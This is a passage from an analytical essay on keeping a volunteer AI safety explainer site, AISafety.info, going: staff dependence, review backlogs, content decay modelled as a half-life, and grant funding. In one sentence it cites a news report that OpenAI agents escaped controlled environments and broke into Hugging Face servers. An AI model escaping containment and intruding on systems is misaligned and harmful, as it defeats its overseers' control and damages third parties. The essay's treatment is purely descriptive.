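But when the researchers asked the developers, many disagreed that losing those people would be a disaster. Developers of 24 systems accepted the result and developers of 27 rejected it. PocketHub's developers were among those who agreed, and their project had lost its only main author, who accounted for 78 percent of its files. Two other systems had survived such a loss. One developer who wasn't worried said, "It's an open source project, anyone can start contributing if they want to."

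That is also true of AISafety.info, and it was true of Arbital's mathematics pages, which very few people wrote. But somebody has to want to do it. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino et al., 2019) found that people who take over when a project's main developers leave are motivated by their own needs. A company that depends on an abandoned program has a good reason to pay one of its programmers to fix it, but an alignment expert doesn't need an explainer in that way.

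AI makes the truck factor even harder to measure. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how AI-generated code affects estimates of who knows a program, and hence its truck factor. In an explainer project, a volunteer might publish 50 AI-drafted answers after a quick read. An estimate based on the change history would then count that volunteer as an expert on all 50, though they may not be one.

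### What carries over to a team of five to ten

A small team can learn very little about its own newcomers from Wikipedia's percentages. If ten people try writing for a site and each has a 25.6 percent chance of staying, the rate for desirable newcomers in early 2006, the site would keep two or three on average, but there is about a 23 percent chance that it would keep one or none. A coordinator who loses nine out of ten can't tell from that number alone whether the site has started treating people badly or has just been unlucky, so she would do better to ask the nine why they left.

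The reason Wikipedia lost people may apply to these projects better than its numbers do. Applicants to AISafety.info could ask for feedback on Discord and discuss it with the person who gave it, which is very different from having an edit undone by a stranger using Huggle. On a team of ten, someone can write personally to every newcomer whose draft isn't good enough, but this takes up the time of the same few people who already do the training.

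Pauses are also more dangerous for a small team. A group of 30 programmers can carry on if one of them disappears for a year, but if a project's only coordinator does, the writers are likely to drift away before she returns. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, a programme for people who want to get into safety research, warned that it is hard to restart a programme once its organisers have moved on. They were short of money and appealing for donations at the time, but the claim is plausible for any project whose main asset is a group of people who know one another.

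Some of this dependence is easy to remove. A second person can hold the hosting login, and a fellow can run the weekly call for new writers while the usual leader listens. Replacing someone's judgement or reputation takes far longer. AISafety.info could have quickly shared plex's passwords with several people, but none of them would have gained Miles's audience.

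## The editorial bottleneck between draft and publication

A site has an editorial bottleneck when drafts arrive faster than its reviewers can assess them. This can happen even with plenty of writers if only a few people can judge whether a draft is good enough. AISafety.info may have had this problem in October 2023, when it had 280 published answers and hundreds of drafts, though some of those drafts were probably waiting for a writer to finish them rather than for a reviewer.

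### From question to live answer

In July 2023, AISafety.info published Jannes Elstner's answer to the question "What are the power-seeking theorems?" These theorems are mathematical results about when AI systems tend to keep many options open. The answer was one of 16 new ones from that month that markov listed in *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023). It probably took the usual route from draft to publication, which AISafety.info described in a guide to its June 2023 write-a-thon.

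The writer starts by picking a question from a short list of suggestions or from the full list of unfinished questions. A writer with a new idea can ask on Discord whether it suits the site. The writer claims the question by leaving a comment in its Google document. If the document holds a draft that nobody has touched for a while, the writer can move it below a line marked "Scratchpad" and start again.

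Most answers are a few paragraphs with links. At the write-a-thon, volunteers could use a language model to write the first draft if they said so in a comment and knew the subject well enough to catch any false claims in the draft. Each answer had one main author, who had the final say during the event, while everyone else could comment and suggest changes. The team could still change the text before publishing it.

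When a draft was in decent shape, the author opened a Discord thread and tagged @feedback to ask for comments. An author who had received a lot of feedback and was highly confident in the result then tagged @reviewer, which was normally the last step before an answer went live. The organisers didn't name the reviewers in the guide or say how many there were. Presumably Miles, as quality control manager, and Kaas, who was developing ways to keep the quality up, could both approve answers.

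A reviewer needs to know the rest of the site as well as the subject, because a newcomer could easily write a good page without knowing that the site already has a similar one. The scratchpad in AISafety.info's document for "What is this site about?" includes a note that someone had noticed similarities to another answer, "What is Stampy's AI Safety Info?"

### The launch that waited for Miles

The site as a whole needed approval too. In a comment under markov's list, plex wrote that the team would promote the site, first on LessWrong and then in videos, once Miles had approved its quality. The LessWrong post came in October 2023, so Miles had presumably approved the site for that audience. The team would delay the full launch on his YouTube channel until they were confident that the site was ready.

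The team didn't say what would make it confident. It could have promised to launch once an outside expert had checked the 50 most important answers, for example. Without a test like that, the team could always find another answer to improve before launching. Still, Miles had good reason to be careful, because he could introduce the site to his viewers only once, and people who landed on a bad answer might not come back.

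The team doesn't seem to have ever announced a full launch. AISafety.info promised in an undated appeal for donations to finish a video with Miles, but that may not have been the launch video. The team also expected a Miles video to bring readers to its 2025 introductions, so his viewers may have got something like the launch without anyone calling it that. If there was a long delay, quality may not have been the only reason, because the redesign needed volunteer programmers and any video needed Miles's time.

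### How a write-a-thon fills the queue

Suppose that *a* drafts arrive each month and the team approves *r* of them. The backlog then grows by

a − r

drafts a month, or shrinks if the team approves more than it receives.

If a weekend write-a-thon added 60 drafts to the queue of a team that approves 15 a month, the team would need four months to clear them, assuming no other drafts arrived. If 10 ordinary drafts also arrived each month, the backlog would shrink by only 5 a month and take a year to clear, and if 15 arrived, it would never shrink.

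AISafety.info held three of these events in about four months, in June, on 25–28 August and in early October. Urja advertised the August event in *Join Stampy's AISafety.info Writing & Editing Hackathon*. If each event had added 60 drafts, and the team had approved 15 a month with nothing else coming in, the backlog would have been 60 after the first event, 90 after the second and 120 after the third. The last draft in that queue would have waited eight months. By then its author might well have left, and the reviewer would have had nobody to ask about confusing sentences.

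The figure of 15 a month is realistic, because AISafety.info published 16 new answers in July 2023. But paid fellows were working that month, and they also overhauled many existing answers. The figure of 60 is a guess and could be far too high.

More volunteers can make the queue longer even if they are all competent. If the reviewers have 30 hours a month between them and an experienced writer's draft takes two hours to check, they can approve 15 drafts a month. A newcomer's draft might take four hours, because the newcomer doesn't know the house style or which objections the site has already answered. If half the drafts come from newcomers, the average is three hours and the team approves 10. If the reviewers also spend 10 hours a month answering the newcomers' questions, they approve six or seven. Recruiting has then brought in more drafts and cut approvals by more than half. Drafts from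 a language model have a similar effect, since they take minutes to produce but somebody still has to check every claim.

Helping other people with their drafts counted towards a fellowship, as in the first call for fellows. Someone who had been helpful could apply without having written anything, and each applicant listed the people who had helped most. But writing more articles also improved an application and raised the chance of winning a prize of up to $1,000. A volunteer who wanted a fellowship or a prize therefore had a reason to start another draft even when the queue was long.

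The organisers used the write-a-thons to choose fellows, and they wrote in the guide that they mostly weren't trying to get articles live during the event. If 60 drafts helped them find five good editors, the backlog might have been worthwhile. The team could have shortened the queue by rejecting weak drafts quickly, but they would have risked losing newcomers, and Wikipedia probably lost newcomers that way.

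### Accurate, simple and complete

An AISafety.info answer has to be correct, make sense to a beginner, and cover the important points. Fixing one of these often makes another worse, which slows reviewers down.

Readers asked for answers that were both simpler and more complete. In the comments on an earlier post in the same series, *Stampy's AI Safety Info* (2023), one reader found the page on outer alignment, the problem of specifying the right goal for an AI system, too abstract and asked for three to five simple examples. In a comment on markov's July list, Thomas Kwa pointed out that the answer about the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, left out mechanistic anomaly detection, the approach it had spent roughly the past year on. This approach looks for signs inside a model that it is producing an answer for an unusual reason. The team promised to update the page. Adding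 the approach makes the answer more complete, but it also gives beginners another hard idea to understand.

Elstner's answer shows how much work it can take to get a single point right. A reader objected that he had defined power incorrectly and that the theorems prove less than people tend to think. The theorems average over a wide range of reward functions, the scoring rules an AI system learns to satisfy, but developers don't pick a scoring rule at random. The reader gave the example of a game that can last a million steps, in which each possible scoring rule rewards stopping at one particular step. On average, the best policy is to play to about halfway, but a developer who wants the system to stop at step 436 can reward stopping there.

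Elstner defended his definition by quoting one of the papers. He agreed that Alex Turner's theorems are about a whole range of possible agents and don't show that any particular one will seek power. He thought later work by Victoria Krakovna improved on this because it doesn't pick reward functions at random. After an exchange of well over a thousand words, the reader decided that most of the disagreement had been about terminology and offered to add a short caveat to the Google document.

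To settle this before publication, a reviewer would have needed to read the papers, which might take a day. The reader who raised it had read two of the three papers the answer listed and was still only 85 percent confident. The caveat also makes the answer harder for the beginners the site most wants to reach. The wording "for most reward functions, the best policy tends to keep options open" is closer to the mathematics, but it is harder to remember than "AI systems will tend to seek power" and would lose many of them.

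The pop-up definitions were also a compromise. One reader of the soft-launch post disliked how the site underlined a technical term every time it appeared, so that "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) could have several pop-up definitions in one paragraph. He suggested defining only a term's first appearance. The AISafety.info team thought this was reasonable, but noted that someone who started halfway down the page might not realise there was a definition.

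### How Distill's editors burned out

Distill's editors had far higher standards and published far fewer articles. The journal ran explanations of machine learning with interactive diagrams, along with new research. Its founders started it because they thought many researchers would write good explanations if these counted as real publications.

By August 2018, a little over a year after its formal launch, Distill (2018) had attracted more than a million readers with only 12 papers. The papers averaged 23 citations each. The editors calculated that this would put Distill in the top 2 percent of academic journals, but admitted the comparison was somewhat unfair because a journal with so few papers can more easily publish only good ones.

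Most researchers couldn't design diagrams like Distill's, so the editors helped them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. For 12 papers, that would be 240 to 960 hours, not counting articles they turned down. The editors were volunteers with full-time research jobs, and they were soon severely over capacity. Some authors' reviews were slow and indecisive. The editors had also offered a prize for explanations and received 59 entries, including lecture series many hours long. They hadn't managed to award it, partly because they were perfectionists about judging.

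Distill's editors tried to fix this by changing the review policy, recruiting another editor, looking for ways to help many authors at once, and giving each author less help. These changes weren't enough, and in July 2021 Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus that might become indefinite. The editors blamed burnout and what they called structural friction, meaning that running a journal got in the way of the work they cared about.

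Much of the friction arose because the same editor helped an author and then decided whether to publish the article. An editor who had spent 50 hours on someone's diagrams found it hard to reject the result, and the rejection was hard for the author to hear. Some authors offered such editors co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward but would have kept the editor from judging the article independently. The editors also wanted to publish their own articles, but they held several back because critics already saw the journal as a way to promote its editors.

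By 2021, Distill's editors also doubted their original idea that being a journal would give unusual articles credibility. Institutions open to unusual work took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and calling Distill a journal didn't persuade the others. The editors concluded that the main obstacle to producing more articles like theirs was the amount of work and the rare mix of scientific and design skills each one required. They considered finding successors but preferred to preserve Distill as it was.

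This is the editors' own account, and they could not tell how much of the burnout came from the long hours and how much from the conflicting roles. They gave authors less help over time and still burned out, which suggests the hours weren't the whole problem, though even the reduced help took significant work.

An AISafety.info answer is a few paragraphs long and shouldn't take 50 hours. Answers don't carry bylines, so an editor can rewrite half a page without a quarrel over co-authorship. The conflict between helping writers and judging their work is harder to avoid on a small team. AISafety.info had separate tags for people who gave feedback and people who approved answers, but with five to ten people in the writing group, some probably did both.

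### Nupedia's seven steps

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger had trouble with expert review before they founded Wikipedia. In 2000, Wales's company Bomis hired Sanger to organise Nupedia, a free encyclopedia. Members of the public could write articles, but each article had to pass a seven-step process run by volunteer experts, most of whom had doctorates.

The first article Nupedia approved, on atonality in music, came out in June or July 2000. By late 2001, as Sanger recalled in *The Early History of Nupedia and Wikipedia* (2005), Nupedia had approved only about 25 articles and had perhaps 150 drafts at various stages. At that pace, it would have needed about ten years to approve those drafts.

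Every extra step gives people another chance to give up. For example, if 80 percent of drafts survive each step, 64 percent get through a two-step process but only 21 percent get through seven steps. Sanger wrote that he and the others had wrongly assumed that many volunteers would patiently work through such a complicated system.

Sanger eventually persuaded the experts to accept a two-step process, in which an editor would pass a promising article to a reviewer who would accept or reject it, but Nupedia never used it. Wikipedia, which had started in January 2001 as a simpler way to produce articles, was taking up his time, and then Bomis could no longer afford to pay him. He thought the simpler process would have produced thousands of articles very quickly. That seems optimistic, because Nupedia would have had to compete for writers with Wikipedia, which had about 3,900 articles by May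 2001.

Sanger was probably right to blame Nupedia's end mainly on neglect and a lack of money for organisers, but Nupedia was slow before Wikipedia existed. By the autumn of 2000, he and Wales had agreed that its low output was likely to be a lasting problem, even though he was still working on it full time and its mailing list would soon have around 2,000 members. More money would have kept Sanger in his job, but it wouldn't by itself have removed any of the seven editorial steps.

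### When strict review is worth it

Distill's early record is a good argument for strict review. Its editors were content to keep the journal small as long as the articles were outstanding, and their 12 papers averaged more than 80,000 readers each. If they had published 100 mediocre papers, they might have had fewer readers and much less influence.

The argument is even stronger for a site about human extinction. Many readers arrive sceptical, and most can't check a technical claim themselves. If a reader catches the site exaggerating what a theorem proves, they may reasonably distrust the other 279 answers. A wrong answer can also spread, because people send links to friends, and other groups planned to use the site's text in their own campaigns.

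But a slow review isn't necessarily a careful one. In 2021, Distill's editors doubted that ordinary peer review catches errors very well. They had noticed that reviewers put vastly more effort into a paper when they felt their review mattered, so they suggested concentrating on important and controversial papers. AISafety.info could do the same. "Wouldn't AIs need to have a power-seeking drive to pose a serious risk?" is worth an afternoon of an expert's time because a sceptical newcomer may well ask it and the answer is contested. One competent reader is probably enough for "How does 'chain-of-thought' prompting work?", which is about getting a model to write out its reasoning.

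### Publishing first and correcting later

The alternative is to publish a draft once it looks reasonable and let readers find the mistakes. Suppose a site has 60 drafts, six of them with a serious error, and each draft would get 50 readers a month. If the site publishes them all at once, the sound pages get 2,700 readings a month and the wrong ones get 300. Publishing first is then better unless a wrong page does more than nine times as much harm as a sound page does good. An error probably doesn't do that much harm on a page that defines a technical term, but it might on one that tells a worried reader how likely extinction is.

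This also depends on somebody finding the errors. Kwa and Elstner's critic both found problems in published answers for free, but they were unusually well-informed readers who came from LessWrong. A viewer who arrived from YouTube would be unlikely to notice that a page had left out a research group's latest approach.

A project that publishes before review still needs someone qualified to check each correction, but readers can use the sound pages in the meantime. A project can also combine the two approaches. Distill reviewed every article before publication and then let readers propose changes on GitHub, where they fixed typos and sometimes made more thorough edits.

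AISafety.info's drafts were already partly public in 2023. A visitor whose search found no live answer could click "I'm asking something else", see a list of unfinished answers and open the documents behind them. The site could have shown those drafts as ordinary pages with a clear warning that nobody had approved them. Readers would have had something to use until the answers were approved, but Miles would still have had to decide whether he wanted his viewers to see the drafts.

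## How answers go out of date

A reviewer can only approve an answer as it is at the time of review. If the subject later changes and the page isn't updated, the page becomes less accurate or useful, which is called content decay. This can begin even if nobody made a mistake, and nothing on the page shows that it has begun.

### How a page decays

In the simplest case, a statement that was once true becomes false. In March 2026, Future of Life Institute's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act* still described the act as "a draft European Union law". The act had entered into force in August 2024, and Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* calls it the world's first law on AI. The institute's page sends readers to a separate website and newsletter for the latest developments. The institute has its own policy team, which may well have kept those up to date but forgotten to update the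 page.

Links also break when someone moves or deletes the page they point to. This matters for short answers, which leave most of the detail to their sources. Broken links are easy to find, because a program can test every link on a site overnight. It's harder for a program to detect when a working link leads to an outdated page.

An example can stop being useful even if it is still true. Suppose an answer illustrates the limits of chatbots with a puzzle they used to get wrong. A reader who has just seen a chatbot solve that puzzle will probably doubt the rest of the answer, even if the argument doesn't depend on the example.

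Arguments go out of date when somebody answers them elsewhere. If a researcher publishes a strong objection to the usual argument that AI systems would resist shutdown, a page that leaves out the objection no longer gives a fair picture of the debate, even if it describes the original argument perfectly. Only someone who follows the literature will notice the omission.

Finally, readers may start asking a question that no page answers. Free Press Journal's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity UN rights chief warns* mentions the July 2026 revelations that OpenAI agents had escaped supposedly controlled environments and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. A newcomer might ask why the agents did this. Nobody could have written that answer in 2023, and an editor who rechecked every existing page would not notice it was missing. Editors are more likely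 to find such gaps by reading what visitors type into AISafety.info's search box.

### Eight answers from AISafety.info

A definition can stay correct for decades, while a description of a company's newest model may be wrong within months. Of eight example answers from AISafety.info, two explain concepts and six are about current models, organisations, governments or forecasts.

This is a small, hand-picked sample, so it can't show what share of the site is out of date. The copies come from what appears to be a test version of the site. Those with a known date are from December 2025 to May 2026, and the live pages may have changed since. None of the copies shows a revision date.

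The answers that explain concepts have held up well. AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence?* explains why agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as getting resources. It relies on Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's list of examples, and the definition doesn't depend on when it was written. The LessWrong copy, AISafety.info's *What is instrumental convergence*, has different wording, so someone has rewritten the answer at least once without needing to change the idea.

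The answer's last paragraph may go out of date before the definition does. It concludes that a goal-directed AI "would by default want to seize control of the world", and further research could make that conclusion look either obvious or careless. The claim is much stronger than the one Jannes Elstner defended in 2023, when he agreed that Turner's theorems don't show that any particular agent will seek power.

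The other concept answer, AISafety.info's *What is AI safety?*, explains how people use overlapping terms such as "AI safety" and "AI alignment". This usage changes slowly, so checking the answer every few years would probably be enough.

The other six are worse. In a copy from May 2026, AISafety.info's *What is GPT-4?* calls GPT-4 one of OpenAI's latest and largest language models "as of Q3 2024", though OpenAI had released GPT-5 nine months before that copy was made. A footnote mentions GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5, which came out in 2025, so somebody edited the page that year but left the old date in the first sentence. The date keeps that sentence from being plainly false, but it doesn't tell a reader in 2026 the main thing they need to know about GPT-4, which is that it's an old model.

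AISafety.info's *Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI?* covers events only up to October 2023, when the United Nations announced an advisory body on AI. The question was in an early batch of new answers, apparently from the spring of 2023, so someone must have updated the answer at least once. But the copy from December 2025 does not include the advisory body's final report, published in September 2024.

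The UN answer would need more work now. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that everyone acknowledged the need for AI governance and asked where the action was, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. Free Press Journal reported that he also said he shared the concern that "advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity". That statement answers the page's question more directly than the page's 2023 quotation from the Secretary-General, who urged people to take scientists' warnings seriously.

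The longest answer in the sample, AISafety.info's *What is everyone working on in AI alignment?*, describes 27 organisations, one of them under the heading "Defunct". The latest date in it is June 2024, when MIRI was moving from technical research to advocacy and governance. Lists like this go out of date quickly because a change at any one organisation can make them wrong. If each of the 26 active organisations had a one-in-ten chance each year of closing or dropping the work described, the whole list would have about a 6 percent chance (0.9²⁶) of still being right after a year.

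Updates to one page don't always reach others. MIRI doesn't appear in AISafety.info's *What is everyone working on in AI governance?*, even though the alignment page says that MIRI was moving into governance. The governance page is meant to cover only "some" groups, so the omission doesn't make it false. Similarly, the alignment page's entry on the Alignment Research Center doesn't mention mechanistic anomaly detection, which Thomas Kwa found in 2023 was missing from a separate answer about the centre. The team promised to fix that answer, but they would have had to update the alignment page separately.

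AISafety.info's *Are Google, OpenAI, etc. aware of the risk?* says that "as of 2024" the leading companies put most of their effort into making AI more capable rather than into safety. This is probably still true, but an outsider can't easily measure it. A maintainer in a hurry might change 2024 to 2026 without checking the claim, which would make the page look more current but no more reliable.

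### A reader's correction, and the copies

The last of the eight, AISafety.info's *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, has had more attention. It gives forecasts from Metaculus "as of July 2025", but most of the individual predictions are from 2023 or earlier. In one from 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch estimates a 45 percent chance of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. That entry will need rewriting in January 2027 whether or not the prediction comes true. The page also describes Yann LeCun as Meta's chief AI scientist, a job he left at the end of 2025.

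Readers found other problems in the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, *When do experts think human level AI will be created*. Algon agreed to reword the description of Metaculus and suggested a footnote saying that most of its forecasters aren't experts in the field but that its record compares well with that of many AI experts. The reader who had complained didn't think a footnote was enough. The answer opens by saying what experts think and then lists Metaculus as support, so anyone who skipped the footnote would still think its forecasts came from experts.

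The May 2026 copy has a shorter footnote, which says that Metaculus "aggregates the predictions of many individuals" and has a decent track record. That's accurate, but the main text still doesn't say who the forecasters are. It also doesn't say who Samotsvety's forecasters are, which the same reader had asked.

A second objection led to a bigger change. The answer had cited a 2023 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047, but had left out the survey's date of 2116 for "full automation of labor". The team added the second date and a combined estimate of 2073. They kept the opening claim that experts think human-level AI is likely to arrive in the reader's lifetime. They admitted some tension with the survey but thought the claim was true on the whole.

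Both problems were there when the team published the answer, so neither was content decay. But the same few people have to fix old mistakes and keep up with new facts. Readers are more likely to report problems on popular pages, so a rarely visited answer can be wrong for years before anyone complains.

Forum copies of the answers add to the work of keeping them current. After removing the claim about self-driving cars from another answer, Algon promised to update the forum's copy to match the site, but said the team wouldn't keep doing that. The forum copies include a note that the latest version is on the site, but someone who doesn't click through may still read and share a claim that the team has withdrawn.

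That one claim also took some effort to check. Algon had based it mainly on figures from the taxi company Waymo, including an average of 17,000 miles without human intervention, and on reports from people in San Francisco. He worried that the company hadn't always recorded human help as an intervention.

### The work needed to stand still

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of this work a site needs. Let N be the number of current answers, meaning those that are still accurate and useful. Suppose a fraction d of them goes out of date each year, and people write or refresh w answers a year. The number of current answers then changes each year by

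w − dN.

If N is large, more answers go out of date than people can replace, so N falls. If N is small, it rises. It settles where the two are equal, at

N = w/d.

It's easier to think about d as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a set of untouched answers to go out of date. For a half-life of h years, d is 0.693/h, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. If the half-life is 18 months, d is about 0.46, and keeping 300 answers current would take about 139 refreshes a year. At four hours each, that comes to about 555 hours a year, or nearly 11 hours a week.

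If the team refreshed only 60 answers a year, the number of current answers would fall from 300 to 237 after one year and 172 after three, eventually settling at about 130. The front page could still accurately advertise 300 answers, because that total would include the outdated ones.

The half-life makes an enormous difference to the workload:

| Half-life | Yearly rate d | Refreshes a year for 300 answers | Hours a year at four hours each |
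|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.39 | 416 | 1,664 |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 208 | 832 |
| 18 months | 0.46 | 139 | 555 |
| 3 years | 0.23 | 69 | 277 |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 21 | 83 |

Keeping the answers current would take one person nearly full time if half of them went out of date within six months, but a volunteer could do it in about one free evening a fortnight if that took ten years.

AISafety.info has, at least briefly, worked fast enough to keep its answers current if they have an 18-month half-life. It published 16 new answers in July 2023, a pace of 192 a year, which is more than the 139 refreshes a year it would need. But refreshing an answer isn't always quicker than writing a new one, and a team that spent all its time on old pages would never add new ones. New answers also increase the later work. With the same half-life, keeping another 100 answers current would require about 46 more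 refreshes a year.

The model is too optimistic because it assumes that maintainers notice at once when an answer goes out of date. In practice, they have to open each answer and check it. Suppose a check takes half an hour and fixing an outdated answer takes another three and a half. If the team checks all 300 answers once a year, it spends 150 hours on checks, finds about 111 outdated answers, and spends another 390 hours fixing them. The total is about 540 hours, close to the original 555, but on average only about 240 answers are current, because some stay outdated for months before their next check.

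### How long the half-life might be

Nobody seems to have measured the half-life of AI safety explainers, so 18 months is a guess. The closest good evidence is from medicine. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews published in journals between 1995 and 2005. A systematic review combines the results of all the relevant trials of a treatment.

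The researchers looked for two kinds of signs that newer evidence called for an update. The first was a numerical change, where a result gained or lost statistical significance or the estimated effect on a main outcome or on deaths changed by at least half. The second was a change in what a doctor would need to know, such as new information about harm. The researchers made these judgements without specialists in each treatment, which they listed as a limitation.

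Half of the reviews showed a sign of being out of date within 5.5 years, 15 percent within one year, and 23 percent within two. These figures test the model's assumption that answers go out of date at a constant rate. With a half-life of 5.5 years, a constant rate would put about 12 percent out of date after one year and 22 percent after two. The assumption therefore fits medicine fairly well, although slightly more reviews than expected went out of date early.

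Seven percent of the reviews already showed a sign of being out of date on the day they were published, because new evidence can appear between the last search for trials and publication. Answers can also go out of date while they wait for an editor. If answers have a half-life of 18 months, about a quarter of the drafts that wait eight months for approval would be outdated before anyone could read them.

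Shojania and colleagues also found that reviews on heart disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others, so a single half-life hides large differences between subjects even within medicine. An explainer site that covers both a 2008 argument and OpenAI's latest model probably has a much wider range. With a half-life of 5.5 years, 300 answers would need only about 38 refreshes a year, but answers about AI companies probably go out of date faster than that.

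### More papers to search

Submissions to arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before journals review them, suggest that AI research is also growing quickly. According to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took almost eight years to double, then doubled again in two. The Insider (2026) and Avasthi (2026) both reported that arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026.

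A sixfold increase in papers doesn't make answers go out of date six times as fast. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make research quicker. According to The Insider, moderators described papers with little in them and single studies split into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was submitting many poor papers. Most of these papers will never change what a beginner needs to know.

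But a maintainer still has to find the few that will. Suppose a four-hour refresh in 2024 included 50 minutes of skimming 50 abstracts. With six times as many abstracts, skimming would take five hours and the whole refresh just over eight. The 139 refreshes in the 18-month case would then take more than 1,100 hours a year, even though answers went out of date no faster.

Maintainers can save time by relying on someone else's survey, if it's recent enough. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 index of research, found that existing maps of the field were "mostly too old to guide you". *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* updated that index the following year, with about an hour spent on each entry. At that speed, 139 refreshes would take only about 139 hours. But the compilers warned that they weren't specialists in most of the topics, and an index entry,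 unlike an explainer answer, doesn't have to explain an argument to a beginner.

### Fewer pages about the news

A site can also reduce the work by choosing its questions carefully. The early batch of answers from AISafety.info covered 26 questions. Roughly a quarter were about what particular organisations or governments were doing or could do, such as "How does Redwood Research do adversarial training?" Most of the others were about concepts and arguments.

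A 300-answer site with the same mix would have about 75 answers that depend on current events and 225 that do not. If the first group had a half-life of one year and the second a half-life of ten, the site would need about 68 refreshes a year, or 270 hours of work. More than three-quarters of those refreshes would go to the 75 answers about current events. Removing 40 of those answers would reduce the total to about 40 refreshes a year, or 160 hours.

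The GPT-4 answer would be easy to remove, since Wikipedia and OpenAI both describe the model and a site about existential risk doesn't need to. The answer on expert forecasts is harder to give up, because many newcomers want to know when human-level AI might arrive, and their interest in the rest of the site may depend on the answer. The team could keep that page current for longer by linking to Metaculus's live forecast instead of copying a number from July 2025. Printing the date when somebody last checked the whole answer would also help. The date of the last edit could mislead readers, because fixing a comma would make a three-year-old forecast look new.

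## Short grants and the funding record of AISafety.info

Keeping 300 answers current would take about 555 hours a year if half of them went out of date within 18 months. At a hypothetical $40 an hour, that would cost about $22,000, less than half of either of the first two grants AISafety.info reported. The site has therefore had enough money for upkeep at times, but those grants paid for writing fellowships, and no funder had promised to pay for work after that.

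### The known grants

In its 2023 funding application, the AISafety.info team reported about $46,000 from Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, a small funder of work on existential risk, and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes donors' money to similar projects. Lightspeed Grants had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger request to fund a software team.

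Lightspeed's final decisions appear in a table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which evaluates applications for wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. "Stampy's AI Safety Info" was to get $99,000, with the $75,000 as a first instalment. A separate row lists another $97,000 for "Miles AI Safety Info". The table doesn't give a purpose for either grant. The $97,000 may have been for the software team after all, or for Miles's own work, so it may not count as income for the site.

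In 2024, AISafety.info received $60,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a speculation grant, an early payment made before the full evaluation, according to the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). The fund's evaluators later recommended only $47,000. Under the fund's rules, the project kept the $60,000 but received nothing more.

AISafety.info doesn't appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The fund said it might add to the announcement's table later, but its list of all grants, which now runs to 2026, still has no 2025 entry for the site. The team may have applied unsuccessfully, or it may not have applied.

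The same list has two entries for 2026, both for general support. Together they come to $81,000 from Tallinn, $81,000 from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and up to $26,000 more from Tallinn in matching funds.

| Date | Source | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| By autumn 2023 | Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens | about $46,000 | Writing fellowships |
| By autumn 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | about $54,000 | Writing fellowships |
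| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants | $99,000 | $75,000 for a fellowship, the rest unknown |
| 2023 | Lightspeed Grants ("Miles AI Safety Info") | $97,000 | Unknown, possibly not for the site |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 | General support |
| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | None listed | |
| Undated | Public appeal | $395 of $40,000 | Keeping the project going |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $162,000, plus up to $26,000 in matching | General support |

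Excluding the matching money, the grants total $518,000, or $421,000 without the Miles row. Tallinn provided well over half of either total. Every known grant between the first two and 2026 came from him, so the site's funding depended on one person even more than its software did.

The team also applied in 2023 to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, but neither side seems to have published the outcome. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have long been Open Philanthropy's main donors, so even if that application failed, some of Moskovitz's money reached the site in 2026.

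AISafety.info isn't a charity, so it needs a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and manages its money. Ashgro Inc has done this since at least 2024, which spares the small team from setting up and running its own charity. The fund recommends a grant to Ashgro to support AISafety.info. Ashgro also receives money for other projects, including AI Safety Camp and AISafety.com. Being the sponsor doesn't oblige it to cover a project's costs when the grants stop.

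### The appeal and the runway

The AISafety.info team wrote in its public appeal that "Stampy is about to die." It usually spent about $12,000 a month and had cut this to $6,000. A copy of the appeal page stored in May 2026 shows $395 raised towards a $40,000 goal.

A project's runway is the time it can keep spending at its current rate before its money runs out. With M dollars in hand and b dollars of spending a month, the runway is M/b months:

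| Money | At $12,000 a month | At $6,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| $395 raised | 1 day | 2 days |
| $40,000 sought | 3.3 months | 6.7 months |
| $60,000 from 2024 | 5 months | 10 months |
| $162,000 from 2026 | 13.5 months | 27 months |

These figures ignore any fee that Ashgro takes, which would shorten the runway a little. The team expected $40,000 to last three to four months, so it must have planned to return to nearly full spending. If it had kept the skeleton crew, the same money would have lasted more than half a year.

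An earlier copy of the project's donation page, Stampy's AI Safety Info, shows $375 from five supporters, an average of $75 each. At that average, the team would have needed 533 donors to reach its goal. The low total may reflect how few people saw the page more than what readers thought of the site.

The appeal is undated, but it seems most likely to be from the second half of 2025 or early 2026, though late 2024 is possible. If paid work began around January 2023 and cost $12,000 a month throughout, the grants up to 2024 would have run out in autumn 2024, or in mid-2025 if the Miles money went to the site. Spending may have varied too much for this estimate to be very reliable. The team also listed the projects it was committed to finishing, a chatbot and a video with Miles, but not the new introductions published in spring 2025. It would probably have mentioned them if they had been half-written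 at the time.

### After the appeal

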